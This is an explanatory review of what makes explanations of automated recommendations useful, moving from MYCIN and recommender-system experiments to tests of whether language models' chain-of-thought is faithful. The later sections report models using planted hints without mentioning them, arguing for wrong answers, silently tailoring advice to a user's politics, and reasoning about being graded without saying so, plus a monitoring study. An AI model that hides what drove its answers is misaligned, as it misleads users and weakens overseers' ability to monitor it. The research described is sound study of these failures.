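# What Makes an Explanation of an Automated Recommendation Good for the User

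## What is being explained, and who is the user?

An automated recommendation is a computer system's output about what someone should choose, do or believe. A streaming service lists films for a viewer. A lender's program rates a loan application and recommends approving or rejecting it. A hospital system proposes a treatment to a doctor. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, answers a question, and the person who asked has to decide whether to believe the answer. These systems work very differently, but research on explaining them has long treated most of them together. Nunes and Jannach's *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations* groups expert systems, decision support systems and recommender systems as "advice-giving systems" and reviews 217 studies of how they explain their advice.

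A recommendation that takes effect without a person's choice is a *decision*, for example when the lender's program sends out refusals by itself.

An explanation is information for a person about why a system produced a particular output. Designers add explanations for various purposes, from winning customers over to helping them catch mistakes. But a true answer to "why?" isn't always an explanation. In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, Besold and Uckelman (2018) imagine a bank customer who asks why the bank refused a loan and is told that the algorithm's output was no. This is true, and even a reason, but it helps the customer about as much as "because I said so" helps a child who wants more candy. For Besold and Uckelman, a reason counts as an explanation only if it is relevant to the purpose behind the question and leaves the hearer able to act in a more informed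 way. It must also be at least roughly true, though they leave open how roughly. For example, in a physics lesson, the wavelength of the light a car reflects explains why it is red. For a friend who knows that the owner prefers other colours, the explanation is that the dealer had only red cars left. If they are right, no single explanation can work for everyone, so a designer has to know who is asking.

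### The user and the decision subject

The *user* is the person who receives the recommendation and must decide what to do with it. The *decision subject* is the person the decision is about. They are the same person for the film list but usually not for the loan, where a loan officer reads the score and the result affects the applicant.

In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) divide the roles more finely into the operator, who enters the inputs and receives the outputs; the executor, who makes the decision that those outputs inform; and the decision subject. Someone planning a drive with a phone app fills all three roles. In their loan example, customer-facing staff operate the system, but senior staff have fixed the rule that turns an output into an answer. The employee at the counter only passes the answer on and has nothing left to decide, so is not a user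 in the sense above. In their medical example, either the doctor or the patient could count as the executor, because the doctor settles which options to put forward and carries the responsibility, but the patient ultimately decides on the treatment.

The roles matter because the people in them want different things from an explanation. A loan officer wants to know whether to go along with this particular score. The applicant wants to know how to get a better one, or whether there are grounds to challenge the refusal, and in some places has a legal right to ask. These wishes can conflict. Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may fear that applicants who understand the system well will game it. The decision subject also can't always count on the user to pass on what matters. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) describes the people who decide with a system's help as buffers between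 its recommendations and more vulnerable people, and some of these decision makers have a legal duty to act in those people's interest. But it also points to settings where the decision maker has no incentive to speak up for the decision subject. An explanation written for a loan officer may do nothing for the applicant, even though one written for a doctor will often serve the patient too.

### From replayed rules to learned models

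Programs that explained their advice appeared in the 1970s with expert systems, which stored a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. The best known is MYCIN, built at Stanford to advise doctors on bacterial infections. Its first explanation feature was a debugging command that printed the current rule as code, and *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* recounts how the team realized that the same rule in English might help a physician. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes the feature that resulted. When MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the doctor could type WHY, and the program printed the rule that needed the fact. In this example, the organism was a gram-negative rod that can live with or without oxygen, so if the infection came from outside the hospital, there was strong evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale)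 that it belonged to the enterobacteria. Typing WHY again moved one goal up the chain of reasoning. Typing HOW moved down the chain, either to the rules behind an earlier conclusion or to something the doctor had typed in, for which the program printed "You said so". In a later survey of 200 physicians, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for a program of this kind. But Swartout, in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981), worked on a program that advised on doses of the heart drug digitalis, and its replayed code mixed medicine with bookkeeping. A doctor could read that the program had moved a thyroid condition from one internal list to another, while the cut in the dose appeared only as a "factor of reduction" of 0.67. Nunes and Jannach add that people outside the field often found such chains of rules hard to follow, so in many cases only the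 developers used them.

Knowledge-based systems declined in the 1990s, and by the 2000s machine learning dominated recommender systems. Nunes and Jannach counted papers by decade and found that work on explanation stagnated while researchers concentrated on getting the recommendations right, then picked up again after 2010. Of the 190 explanation techniques and tools they classified, 104 gave the user some trace of the system's reasoning steps. That older method often fails with learned models, because they have no such steps in a form that a person could read. Training sets a large number of numerical weights to fit past data, and seeing those weights would not help a viewer understand why a film was recommended. Besold and Uckelman, drawing on earlier work by Burrell, give three sources of this opacity: the owner may keep the workings secret, the person affected may be unable to read code,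 and calculation over very many variables may not correspond to any reasoning on a human scale. They expect explanations to help with the last two and see secrecy as much harder to cure. Language models can write reasons for their answers, but those reasons are also generated output, and nothing guarantees that they match the computation behind the answer.

### How the output arose, and why it is a good choice

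A user who asks "why?" may want to know how the system arrived at its output or why the output is a good one. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question and distinguishes it from a *justification*, which gives reasons to think a decision is good but doesn't necessarily describe how it was made.

MYCIN could explain in this sense without being able to justify. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* analyzes one of its rules, which barred the antibiotic tetracycline for patients under eight. The program could cite the rule but not the reason for it, that the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, because nobody had entered that reason and the rule worked without it. Swartout compares this to baking a cake successfully without knowing why the recipe calls for baking powder.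 His remedy was a second program that wrote the medical program from stated goals and medical facts and recorded each step, so that the reasons for a line of code were available when a doctor asked.

In online shopping and streaming, an explanation often gives reasons to like an item rather than an account of how the algorithm chose it. *J-Recs* (Park, Kan and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that generates reasons why a customer might like an item, using data such as purchase history and product attributes. The method can work on the output of any recommendation algorithm only because it does not depend on how the algorithm made its choice. The reasons it gives may be good grounds for trying the item even if the algorithm ranked it highly for a different reason. That may be enough for someone choosing a film, but a loan applicant trying to find out what went wrong needs to know how the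 refusal actually came about.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) reserves the word "justification" for the wider case for using a model at all, across everyone it might be applied to. Developers and authorities are responsible for making that case, since ordinary decision subjects can't reasonably be expected to have the statistical training to judge whether a model is reliable. An applicant could accept that the lender's model is sound in general and still reasonably question one refusal.

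### A loan scorer

An invented lender, with a program simple enough to work through by hand, helps to fix the remaining terms. The program computes

score = 2 × income − 3 × missed payments + years at address

with income in units of €10,000, and the lender approves any application that scores 3 or more. One applicant earns €30,000 a year, has missed two payments and has lived at the same address for one year. The score is 2 × 3 − 3 × 2 + 1 = 1, two points short, and the lender refuses.

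### Terms for judging an explanation

*Faithfulness*, which some writers call soundness, means that the explanation correctly reports what produced the output. *Plausibility* means that it sounds convincing to people, whether or not it is faithful. "You missed two payments, and that took six points off" is faithful to the loan scorer. "You asked for too much on your income" is plausible, since lenders do reason that way, but it is false here because the formula doesn't include the size of the loan. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that researchers often conflate the two. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a judge reads a prediction of reoffending and assumes the model used the reasons given. A faithful explanation describes the system accurately even if the system is wrong about the world. If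 missed payments are a poor guide to who will repay, a faithful explanation of the refusal still has to mention them, and that is how someone might notice the problem.

An explanation has *completeness* to the extent that it covers everything that determined the output. The remark about missed payments leaves out income, address and the pass mark, while the full sum and the pass mark cover everything that went into this refusal. *Comprehensibility* is how well the intended person can understand the explanation and use it to predict or question the system. An applicant who understands the formula can work out that one more year at the same address, with nothing else changed, would bring the score to 2 and lead to another refusal. Scott and colleagues already wanted both for MYCIN, which would ideally give its users "a complete, understandable answer" to any sort of question about the system.

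A *checkable explanation* lets the user test the recommendation or its reasons with less effort than working out the answer alone. The two missed payments are checkable because the applicant can look through old bank statements, and if one of the two is a clerical error, the score becomes 4. An assurance that the system considered the applicant's whole financial situation gives the applicant nothing to look up. A language model can make its answer checkable by giving a quotation and a page number, provided the reader has the source.

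The loan scorer is *readable in itself* because the formula that computes the score is also the explanation. A *post-hoc explanation* is produced afterward for a system that is not readable. The lender would need one if it replaced the formula with a large neural network. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against assuming that a model is readable in itself just because it is described that way. For example, researchers had regarded attention weights, which are numbers inside many language-processing networks, as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on whether they were faithful.

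Explanations also differ in scope. A *local* explanation concerns one output, like the sum that ended in 1, and a *global* explanation concerns the whole system, like the formula with its pass mark. Besold and Uckelman point out that normally only a global explanation can be given before a decision. They allow an exception for models simple and fixed enough to predict. The loan scorer is one such model, because the applicant could have computed the refusal before applying. Researchers often use "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" interchangeably, as Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, a review of 100 articles.

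Two more terms describe what the user does with the recommendation. *Appropriate reliance* is following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, and *overreliance* is following it when it is wrong. Suppose a loan officer who can overrule the score sees the 1, but also has a letter showing that one of the missed payments was the bank's own mistake. Approving the loan would be appropriate reliance, and refusing it would be overreliance. An officer who ignored every score would never over-rely on the system, but would not be relying on it appropriately either, because some of the scores are right. Neither term describes the explanation, since the officer may see the full formula and the applicant's sum, understand both, and still refuse the loan.

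## What can an explanation do for the user, and do these aims conflict?

An explanation can achieve one of its designer's aims while failing at another. Researchers on recommender systems usually work from seven aims listed by Nava Tintarev and Judith Masthoff. The definitions in the table follow their 2012 paper, *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*.

| Aim | What the explanation should do | Common ways to measure it |
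|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Explain how the system works | Ask users whether they understand the basis of the recommendation, or test them |
| Scrutability | Let users tell the system it is wrong | Ask users whether they could correct it |
| Trust | Increase users' confidence in the system | Questionnaires, or how often people log in again |
| Effectiveness | Help users make good decisions | Compare a user's ratings of an item before and after trying it |
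| Persuasiveness | Convince users to try or buy | Clicks, or how likely people say they are to try the item |
| Efficiency | Help users decide faster | Time spent reading or deciding |
| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more enjoyable to use | Ask users how good the explanation is |

Balog and Radlinski (2020), in *Measuring Recommendation Explanation Quality*, call this the canonical list in their field.

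Transparency differs from effectiveness in much the same way that explaining an output differs from justifying it. "Customers who bought this item also bought" gives a shopper some idea of how the algorithm works, while "It is a funny comedy" may help someone choose a film regardless of how the algorithm picked it. Scrutability goes further than transparency because it also lets the user correct the system's behavior.

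Effectiveness, efficiency, transparency and scrutability serve the user fairly directly. Persuasiveness serves the user only if the item suits them, but the shop makes the sale either way. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) points out that every recommender has to be useful to its operator by some measure, so operators can be expected to care about persuasion. Trust and satisfaction could serve either side. Viewers benefit from trusting a system that recommends well, but a company gains from their trust even when its recommendations are poor.

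The aims can also conflict. Mentioning more features of a camera may help a buyer choose well but slows the choice down. Transparency may raise or lower trust, depending on what users think of how the system works. Balog and Radlinski cite one study in which transparency increased trust and another that found no relation between the two.

### Persuasion and good decisions

The best-known early experiment, by Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl in 2000, measured persuasion. They showed people film recommendations with different explanations and asked how likely they were to see each film. According to *The Effectiveness of Personalized Movie Explanations* (Tintarev and Masthoff, 2008), the most persuasive explanation was a bar chart of how similar users had rated the film, with one bar each for "good", "ok" and "bad". Naming a favourite actor or actress also had a strong effect, though responses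 varied widely. Showing the system's confidence made no significant difference. But the ratings behind the charts were mostly positive, and the experiment does not show whether people would have liked the films that the chart made them want to see.

Bilgic and Mooney (2005), in *Explaining Recommendations*, directly measured how accurately people could judge a book from an explanation alone. Participants rated a book after seeing only the explanation, then rated it again after reading online reviews, which stood in for reading the book. The first rating minus the second is positive if the explanation oversold the book and negative if it undersold it. The type of bar chart that had seemed most persuasive led people to overestimate the books, so it seemed misleading on this measure.

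The average gap can hide errors because gaps in opposite directions cancel. Suppose an explanation leads a reader to rate one book 6 and another 2, but she would rate both 4 after reading them. The gaps are +2 and −2, so they average zero even though both first ratings were far off. Bilgic and Mooney therefore also checked whether ratings before and after reading correlated. Tintarev and Masthoff averaged the size of the gap regardless of its sign, which gives 2 in this example.

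They used this measure to test whether an explanation helps more if it mentions what the user cares about. In the 2008 experiment, 46 students and university staff each rated ten random films on a scale of 1 to 7, first from an explanation and then after reading reviews on Amazon. One group learned only whether the film was in a top-100 list. A second group got the genre and a random feature, and a third got the genre and the feature they had called most important, such as the lead actors. The average gaps between the two ratings were 1.38, 1.14 and 1.40 respectively, with no significant differences between the groups. But the third group rated the explanations themselves highest, at 3.09 compared with 2.50 for random features.

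The conflict was sharper with cameras. The standard explanation gave price, brand and type, while the personalized one gave the three features that mattered most to the participant. Participants rated the personalized explanations higher (3.27 against 2.38), even though these helped them less, leaving a gap of 1.88 against 1.14.

However, participants answered "no opinion" for 16.7% of the cameras with standard explanations but only 1.6% with personalized ones. The gaps exclude those answers, so some of the advantage of standard explanations may have come from people declining to guess when they would have guessed badly. Tintarev and Masthoff treat a better score as less reliable when more answers are missing. In a second film experiment, the non-personalized explanations had both a smaller gap (0.96 against 1.33) and fewer missing answers, but the difference in gaps was not significant.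 Over the whole series, including a fourth experiment in which people watched short films instead of reading reviews, Tintarev and Masthoff conclude that personalization harmed effectiveness, though it may have improved satisfaction.

The camera experiment also included a bar chart of customer ratings, which did not lead people to overestimate. Several participants were suspicious of charts with hardly any bad ratings. One wrote that "everybody cannot possibly rate this good". Such a chart did lead people to overestimate in Bilgic and Mooney's study, so its effect may depend on whether people notice that the ratings are one-sided.

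### Asking users whether they liked it

Measuring a gap takes two ratings and some way of trying the item, so many researchers use a questionnaire instead. To see what such questionnaires measure, Balog and Radlinski studied all seven aims together. They had 240 people describe their taste in films. Crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, then chose a film for each person and wrote a short explanation to serve one of the aims, and other workers voted for the best explanations. Of the original 240 people, 107 then rated explanations from 1 to 4 on a statement for each aim, such as "makes me want to watch this movie" for persuasiveness. They also rated a reversed version of each statement as a check.

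All seven ratings correlated at least moderately. Persuasiveness, trust, satisfaction, effectiveness and efficiency were closely related, and satisfaction was the best predictor of the rest. Transparency and scrutability were less closely related to those five and to each other. Noise may partly explain this for scrutability, because ratings of its two statements were less consistent than those for any other aim (Cronbach's alpha was 0.67, where 1 means perfect consistency). Noise is a less likely explanation for transparency, which had an alpha of 0.80, about the same as satisfaction.

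The correlation shows that people who like an explanation also believe that it helps them, but not that the aims hardly conflict or that one question about satisfaction covers most of them. Participants rated effectiveness through the statement "helps me to determine how well I will like this movie", and nobody compared their answers with how much they liked the film later. The camera experiment measured whether explanations did help, and how much people liked an explanation didn't match how much it helped them. A satisfaction score therefore can't distinguish an explanation that helped the user decide well from one that only helped the seller.

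People also gave explanations much higher marks when the film appealed to them, so the score doesn't measure the explanation alone. As a baseline, Balog and Radlinski showed some films with an ordinary synopsis from a search engine, which gave no reason for the recommendation. When people judged one film at a time, the synopsis scored nearly as high as the best group of written explanations on satisfaction (3.00 against 3.07) and trust (3.24 against 3.25). It was significantly worse than that group only on transparency (2.76 against 3.37), and this difference was not significant when people judged three films at once.

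Explanations written to increase trust didn't reliably do so. In the one-film version, they got the lowest trust score of any group, 2.76, while explanations written to help a friend decide got 3.25. This result didn't recur in the three-film version, and the groups had only about 30 ratings each. For studies that can't cover all seven aims, Balog and Radlinski suggest asking about satisfaction, transparency and scrutability.

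### Explanations with nothing in them

A synopsis at least tells people about the film, but other researchers have tried explanations that contain no information, often called *placebo* explanations. The idea goes back to an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the researcher had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed if they were given no reason, 94% if the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% if the reason was only "because I have to make copies".

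Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, ran a similar test with a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people planned meals for an imagined mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. None of the ten people without an explanation chose it. Four of ten did when the app gave an empty explanation, stating that the recommendation would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm", and four of ten did when a fuller explanation mentioned calories and personal details. Two of the people without an explanation agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who had the empty explanations and all ten who had the fuller ones.

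The groups were tiny, everyone had a background in computing, and choosing the salad wasn't clearly a mistake, since the mother would accept it if the alternatives set her progress back a lot. But eight of the ten people given empty explanations also agreed that these had made the algorithm more understandable. The mock-up had no algorithm, so even the fuller explanations didn't describe a real one. A question about transparency may distinguish a film synopsis, which isn't presented as a reason for the recommendation, from a real explanation, but fail to distinguish a sentence that only has the form of an explanation.

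Another experiment suggests the opposite. In *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, Ooge, Kato and Verbert tested 37 pupils aged 13 to 18 on a website that recommended maths exercises. This site had a working algorithm, and the real explanation showed pupils how many attempts they would probably need and how many their peers had needed. It raised trust compared with both a placebo ("this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated") and no explanation, on a scale that combined several questions, including ones about competence, honesty and transparency. On a single question about trust, the increase was not significant. The placebo made no significant difference compared with no explanation. Ooge and colleagues also mention an image-recognition study by Nourani and others (2019), in which placebo explanations made people think the system was less accurate.

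An experiment with 12 or 13 pupils per group could easily miss a moderate placebo effect, so the two results don't flatly contradict each other. Empty explanations seem likely to work on some people in some settings, but it isn't safe to count on the effect or rule it out. Both teams recommend comparing a new explanation with an empty one as well as with none. Otherwise, a rise in trust might come from the mere presence of an explanation rather than its content.

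### How researchers evaluate explanations now

There is still no agreed standard for evaluating explanations. After reading 1,012 papers for a survey, Wardatzky, Inel and Bernstein observed in *Toward Operationalizing a Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Recommender Systems Explanations* (2025) that two kinds of research are rarely combined. People who develop explanation methods mostly score the output by computer, for example by how closely a generated text resembles customer reviews. This measure is doubtful because customers seldom review a product that merely met their expectations. People who study users often show them simulated explanations, as most of the experiments above did. For example, crowd workers wrote Balog and Radlinski's explanations, and Tintarev and Masthoff picked their films at random. Simulation makes it easier to isolate the effect of the wording, but leaves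 open whether a working recommender could produce explanations as good.

Wardatzky and colleagues want researchers to study the whole process, from how a method generates an explanation to how the explanation affects users. They also want researchers to report how many recommendations a method can't explain. One method, for example, can explain a film recommendation only if enough similar users have watched the film. They point out that, in user studies, asking people whether an explanation improved their understanding may give a different result from testing their understanding before and after they see it.

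Scrutability has a similar problem, because finding out whether users can correct a system requires letting them try, and studies often ask about their sense of control instead. *Whom do Explanations Serve?* (Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 124 papers with 158 user studies and found that the papers claiming to evaluate scrutability had assessed how much control people felt they had. Stray and colleagues cite research in which controls that did nothing increased satisfaction, and other research in which users failed to notice even large effects of controls that worked.

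### Differences between users

Users also disagree about what an explanation should contain, which averages don't show. In the camera experiment, the standard set of price, brand and type got only 8% of the votes when participants picked the features that mattered to them. On the maths website, one pupil called the explanation "correct and satisfactory", another complained that it gave only a number of attempts and no specific reason, and a third hadn't really read it. Ooge and colleagues conclude that designers should tailor explanations to the user.

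It is hard to say how explanations affect users. Wardatzky and colleagues surveyed studies from 2017 to 2022, whose participants often don't represent the people who would use the system. Many experiments on people come from rich Western countries, and crowd workers on one popular platform are younger and better paid than the average in their countries. Wardatzky and colleagues also could not pool the studies' results because the methods differed so much.

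Some of the clearest evidence about personality concerns persuasion. The survey describes a music experiment in which listeners with different personalities responded to different kinds of justification, but were not very good at predicting which kind would persuade them most. In another study, explanations tailored to personality persuaded people to take up films that had not interested them before. A company could use this knowledge to help users or to sell to them more efficiently. Letting users choose their own style of explanation does not fully protect them, because they may choose what they enjoy, as with the cameras, and can misjudge what sways them.

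### Are trust and satisfaction good aims anyway?

A designer might reply that trust and satisfaction are legitimate aims, and would largely be right. People who distrust a good recommender miss films they would have enjoyed, and a service that is pleasant to use is to that extent better for the viewer. Even persuasion can help someone if it gets them to try a film they end up loving.

Users' trust can also depend on whether an explanation is accurate and relevant. In Tintarev and Masthoff's 2008 experiment, many participants felt that the genres were wrong and said this reduced their trust. One participant, who had named Stanley Kubrick as a favourite director, reported "a loss of trust" after the explanation didn't mention that he had made the film. In earlier work by the same researchers, users found overselling less helpful than underselling, and overselling lowered their opinion of an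 explanation more when the item was expensive. So a company that wants customers to come back has some reason to care about effectiveness as well.

But this only works if users find out when the recommendation was bad. *Explaining the Unexplainable* (Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues, 2024) studied misleading explanations of unreliable predictions and urges particular caution with tasks that are hard to evaluate. A viewer can judge a recommended film after watching it, but a loan officer who turns an applicant away never learns whether that person would have repaid. The officer's trust in the system could therefore stay high however many good applicants it rejects. In such cases, a high trust score means very little unless someone also checks what officers do when the system is wrong.

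## How can anyone tell whether an explanation is faithful to the system?

Suppose the lender from the earlier example uses a language model to write its refusal letters. The letter to the applicant who scored 1 gives "short time with your current employer" as the reason. That reason is false, because the loan scorer has no input for employment. It sounds right only because the applicant changed jobs a year ago and many lenders consider that.

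Anyone who has a system's formula can check whether an explanation is faithful to it. Nobody can read a large neural network in the same way, and Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers shouldn't ask people to judge faithfulness. People who understood the system well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. Others can report only whether the explanation resembles a reason they would find sensible, so their ratings measure plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg also object to tests that rely on answers people have marked as correct, since a faithful explanation of a wrong answer may describe reasoning that no sensible person would follow.

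Better decisions by users don't prove that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights the words a text classifier supposedly relied on. The program highlights random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when the classifier is wrong. Users make fewer mistakes because they trust the outputs whose highlights look sensible, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier works.

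A user also cannot infer from a correct answer that the reasoning given for it is faithful. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measured the correctness of language models' answers and the faithfulness of their reasoning, and found no consistent relation between the two.

Researchers have several ways to test explanations against what the system does, but each can pass a false explanation or fail a true one.

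### Comparing the system with a simpler stand-in

One way to explain an unreadable system is to build a simpler model that copies its outputs, such as a short list of rules, and show people that instead. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, call such a stand-in a surrogate, or a mimic if it covers the whole system. The usual test is *fidelity*, the share of cases in which the two agree:

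fidelity = cases where the stand-in and the system give the same output ÷ all cases tested

If the explanation is not itself a program, people can act as the stand-in. They get the input and the explanation, without access to the system, and guess the system's output.

Low fidelity is bad news, because a stand-in that would have approved the loan can't be a correct account of why the lender refused it. High fidelity means less. To conclude that the stand-in works like the system, one has to assume that two models with the same outputs reason in the same way, and they may not. Suppose every applicant in the lender's records had spent exactly as long with their employer as at their address. Then the formula

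score = 2 × income − 3 × missed payments + years with employer

would match the real scorer on all of them. Its fidelity would be 100%, and it would support the false letter. The difference would come out only when someone moved house without changing jobs. Real data are rarely this tidy, but inputs that go together are common. Jacovi and Goldberg also cite work by Wiegreffe and Pinter, who showed how to train models that mimic another model's predictions and yet yield different explanations.

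### Changing the inputs

The false letter fails a more direct test, which is to change the applicant's details and see whether the score changes. The score stays at 1 no matter how many years with an employer the application lists. Deleting the two missed payments raises it to 7 and turns the refusal into an approval.

Researchers use the same idea on explanations that rank inputs by importance. They measure how far the output moves when they delete the top-ranked inputs (*comprehensiveness*) and how far it moves when they keep only those inputs (*sufficiency*):

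comprehensiveness = size of the change from the full output to the output without the top-ranked inputs

sufficiency = size of the change from the full output to the output with only the top-ranked inputs

A good ranking should make the first number large and the second small. If an explanation of the refusal ranks missed payments first, comprehensiveness is 6. But keeping only the missed payments gives a score of −6, which is 7 away from the real one, so the explanation, which is true but incomplete, does badly on sufficiency. (The lender would still refuse at −6, so the result also depends on whether one tests the score or the decision.)

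Deleting an input to see whether the decision changes can give misleading results when inputs don't act independently. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a past bankruptcy or two missed payments. If an applicant has both, deleting either one changes nothing, so neither appears to matter, even though each is enough for a refusal. Deleting an input can also be hard to define. Setting income to zero, for example, describes an applicant with no income, whom the system may treat in some unusual way, rather than an application with the income left out.

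A counterfactual explanation is easier to test because it names the change to make. "With one fewer missed payment, we would have approved you" is correct, since the score would be 4. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) applies this test to language models. A model edits its input to try to change its own answer, and the researchers run the edited version to see whether the answer changes. They also score how close the edit is to the original, because a big enough edit can change almost any answer. Our applicant would be approved with an income of €10 million, but that does little to explain the refusal.

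With language models, researchers can change the explanation as well as the input. Many models write out their steps, called a *chain of thought*, before answering. One test replaces the whole chain with three dots. If the answer stays the same, the written steps were not contributing to it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, use this test and another that makes the model unlearn one reasoning step at a time. Both tests can show that the text, or a step in it, matters to the answer, but not that the text mentions everything else that mattered.

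Sometimes the written steps show that an explanation is unfaithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that wrongly calculated the longest side of a triangle as 16, then used the correct length, 13, a few lines later without mentioning the correction. Following the written steps literally would not lead to the model's answer, so the model must have done some of the work outside them.

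### Planting a hint

Omissions are hard to catch because researchers usually don't know what an explanation should have mentioned. They can get around this by planting an influence themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". If the model switches to A, the hint presumably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it:

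admission rate = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all switched answers

Turpin and colleagues ran the best-known early version of this test in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position for the new question too. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models argued in detail for the wrong answers without ever mentioning the pattern.

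In 2025 Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. Barez and colleagues describe one prompt that contained a trigonometry problem and the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, partly by treating a result of 0.8 as 4/5 and then taking the numerator. The chains of reasoning that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it.

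These figures came from only two models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions. The admission rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so very low rates are not inevitable. A model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did.

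Young's keyword search also found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only about 28.6% of the answer text. This gap matters more to users because chat services often hide or shorten the thinking text, so someone who reads only the answer may miss an influence that the model had acknowledged in its thinking.

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested 11 models in December 2025 and found that they mentioned the hint in only 20.7% of 1,908 trials. This rate is not comparable with those above because it includes trials in which the model ignored the hint and so had less reason to mention it. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, the models answered yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta takes this as evidence that they had noticed the hint and chosen not to report it. The follow-up alone is weak evidence for that, because the models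 could still reread the hint and the question practically suggested the answer.

Telling the models in advance to report any hints raised the rate to 100%, but they also reported hints in 68.2% of questions that had none, and their accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points.

A multiple-choice question with the answer slipped in is a long way from ordinary use. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, came closer to how assistants give advice. In one of their scenarios, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the model has information about the user's politics. Sometimes this is a plain summary and sometimes raw material such as emails or browsing history. It arrives either in the user's own message or through a tool, as when an assistant looks something up. The researchers counted an answer only if the model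 had taken no firm position without the information. They then calculated

silent tailoring = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states the decision to tailor)

If half the answers follow the user's preference and the reasoning mentions this in 40% of those cases, the rate of silent tailoring is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

All 15 models stated the decision less often when the information came through a tool, and also when they had to infer the preference from raw material. Silent tailoring was 0.03 to 0.21 higher for tools than for user messages. An instruction to name the source of every relevant piece of information narrowed this gap in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because silent tailoring became more common with user messages, which isn't really an improvement. Tailoring advice to someone's views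 may be fine, but a person asking about the vote would probably want to know that the answer relied on their old emails.

### Does leaving out the hint make an explanation unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava think planted-hint experiments wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A network's computation involves a vast number of operations, and any explanation in sentences has to leave most of them out. In their experiments with three small models, the hint test classed at least 80% of the explanations as unfaithful. But many of these, more than half in some models, passed one of the tests that alter the reasoning.

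They also sampled many explanations for each question to see whether any mentioned the hint. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it was close to 0.9 for one model and below 0.5 for the other two. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in the question's metadata or marked with black squares. Even the 0.9 result offers little reassurance to a user, who normally sees one explanation. If a model mentioned the hint in only 13% of its attempts, and the attempts were independent, at least one of 16 would mention it about 89% of the time.

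The rest of an explanation can be true even if it omits a hint. But some explanations in these experiments are false, like the derivation that turned 0.8 into 4. And if the omitted hint decided the answer, a user who relies on the remaining reasons will be misled, even if each of them played some part.

In August 2025, the evaluation group METR published a more optimistic result in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*. METR argues that the earlier hints were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything down. It replaced the multiple-choice questions with hard maths problems, to rule out lucky guesses, and wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty, some of which took several steps to decode. Among 21,272 cases in which the models needed written reasoning to use the clue, METR found only three where the text plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the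 steps. Another language model, reading the reasoning without seeing the clue, detected 99.3% of the cases in which a clue had been used and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others.

METR was asking whether someone monitoring a model could catch it doing something wrong, and used a looser standard of faithfulness than most users would. In one of its illustrations, a model says it saw "in a dream" that it should multiply 8 by 2, adds 7, and gives the clue's answer, 23. This meets METR's standard because all the steps are there. A monitor would become suspicious, but a student trying to learn the method would be misled about where the numbers came from. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on clues, and acknowledges that this could have made them mention the clues more often.

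Without such a prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the hints more than 85% of the time. Hint tests produce no data when a model doesn't take the hint, and newer models take hints less and less often. Anthropic wrote in the documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Models' explanations may still be unfaithful. Anthropic reports that its later model Mythos 5 often reasons about being graded, and that this is "not always verbalized".

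Whether an explanation mentions a hint the model followed depends on what counts as mentioning it. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates of mention up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so differences of a few points between models or studies mean little.

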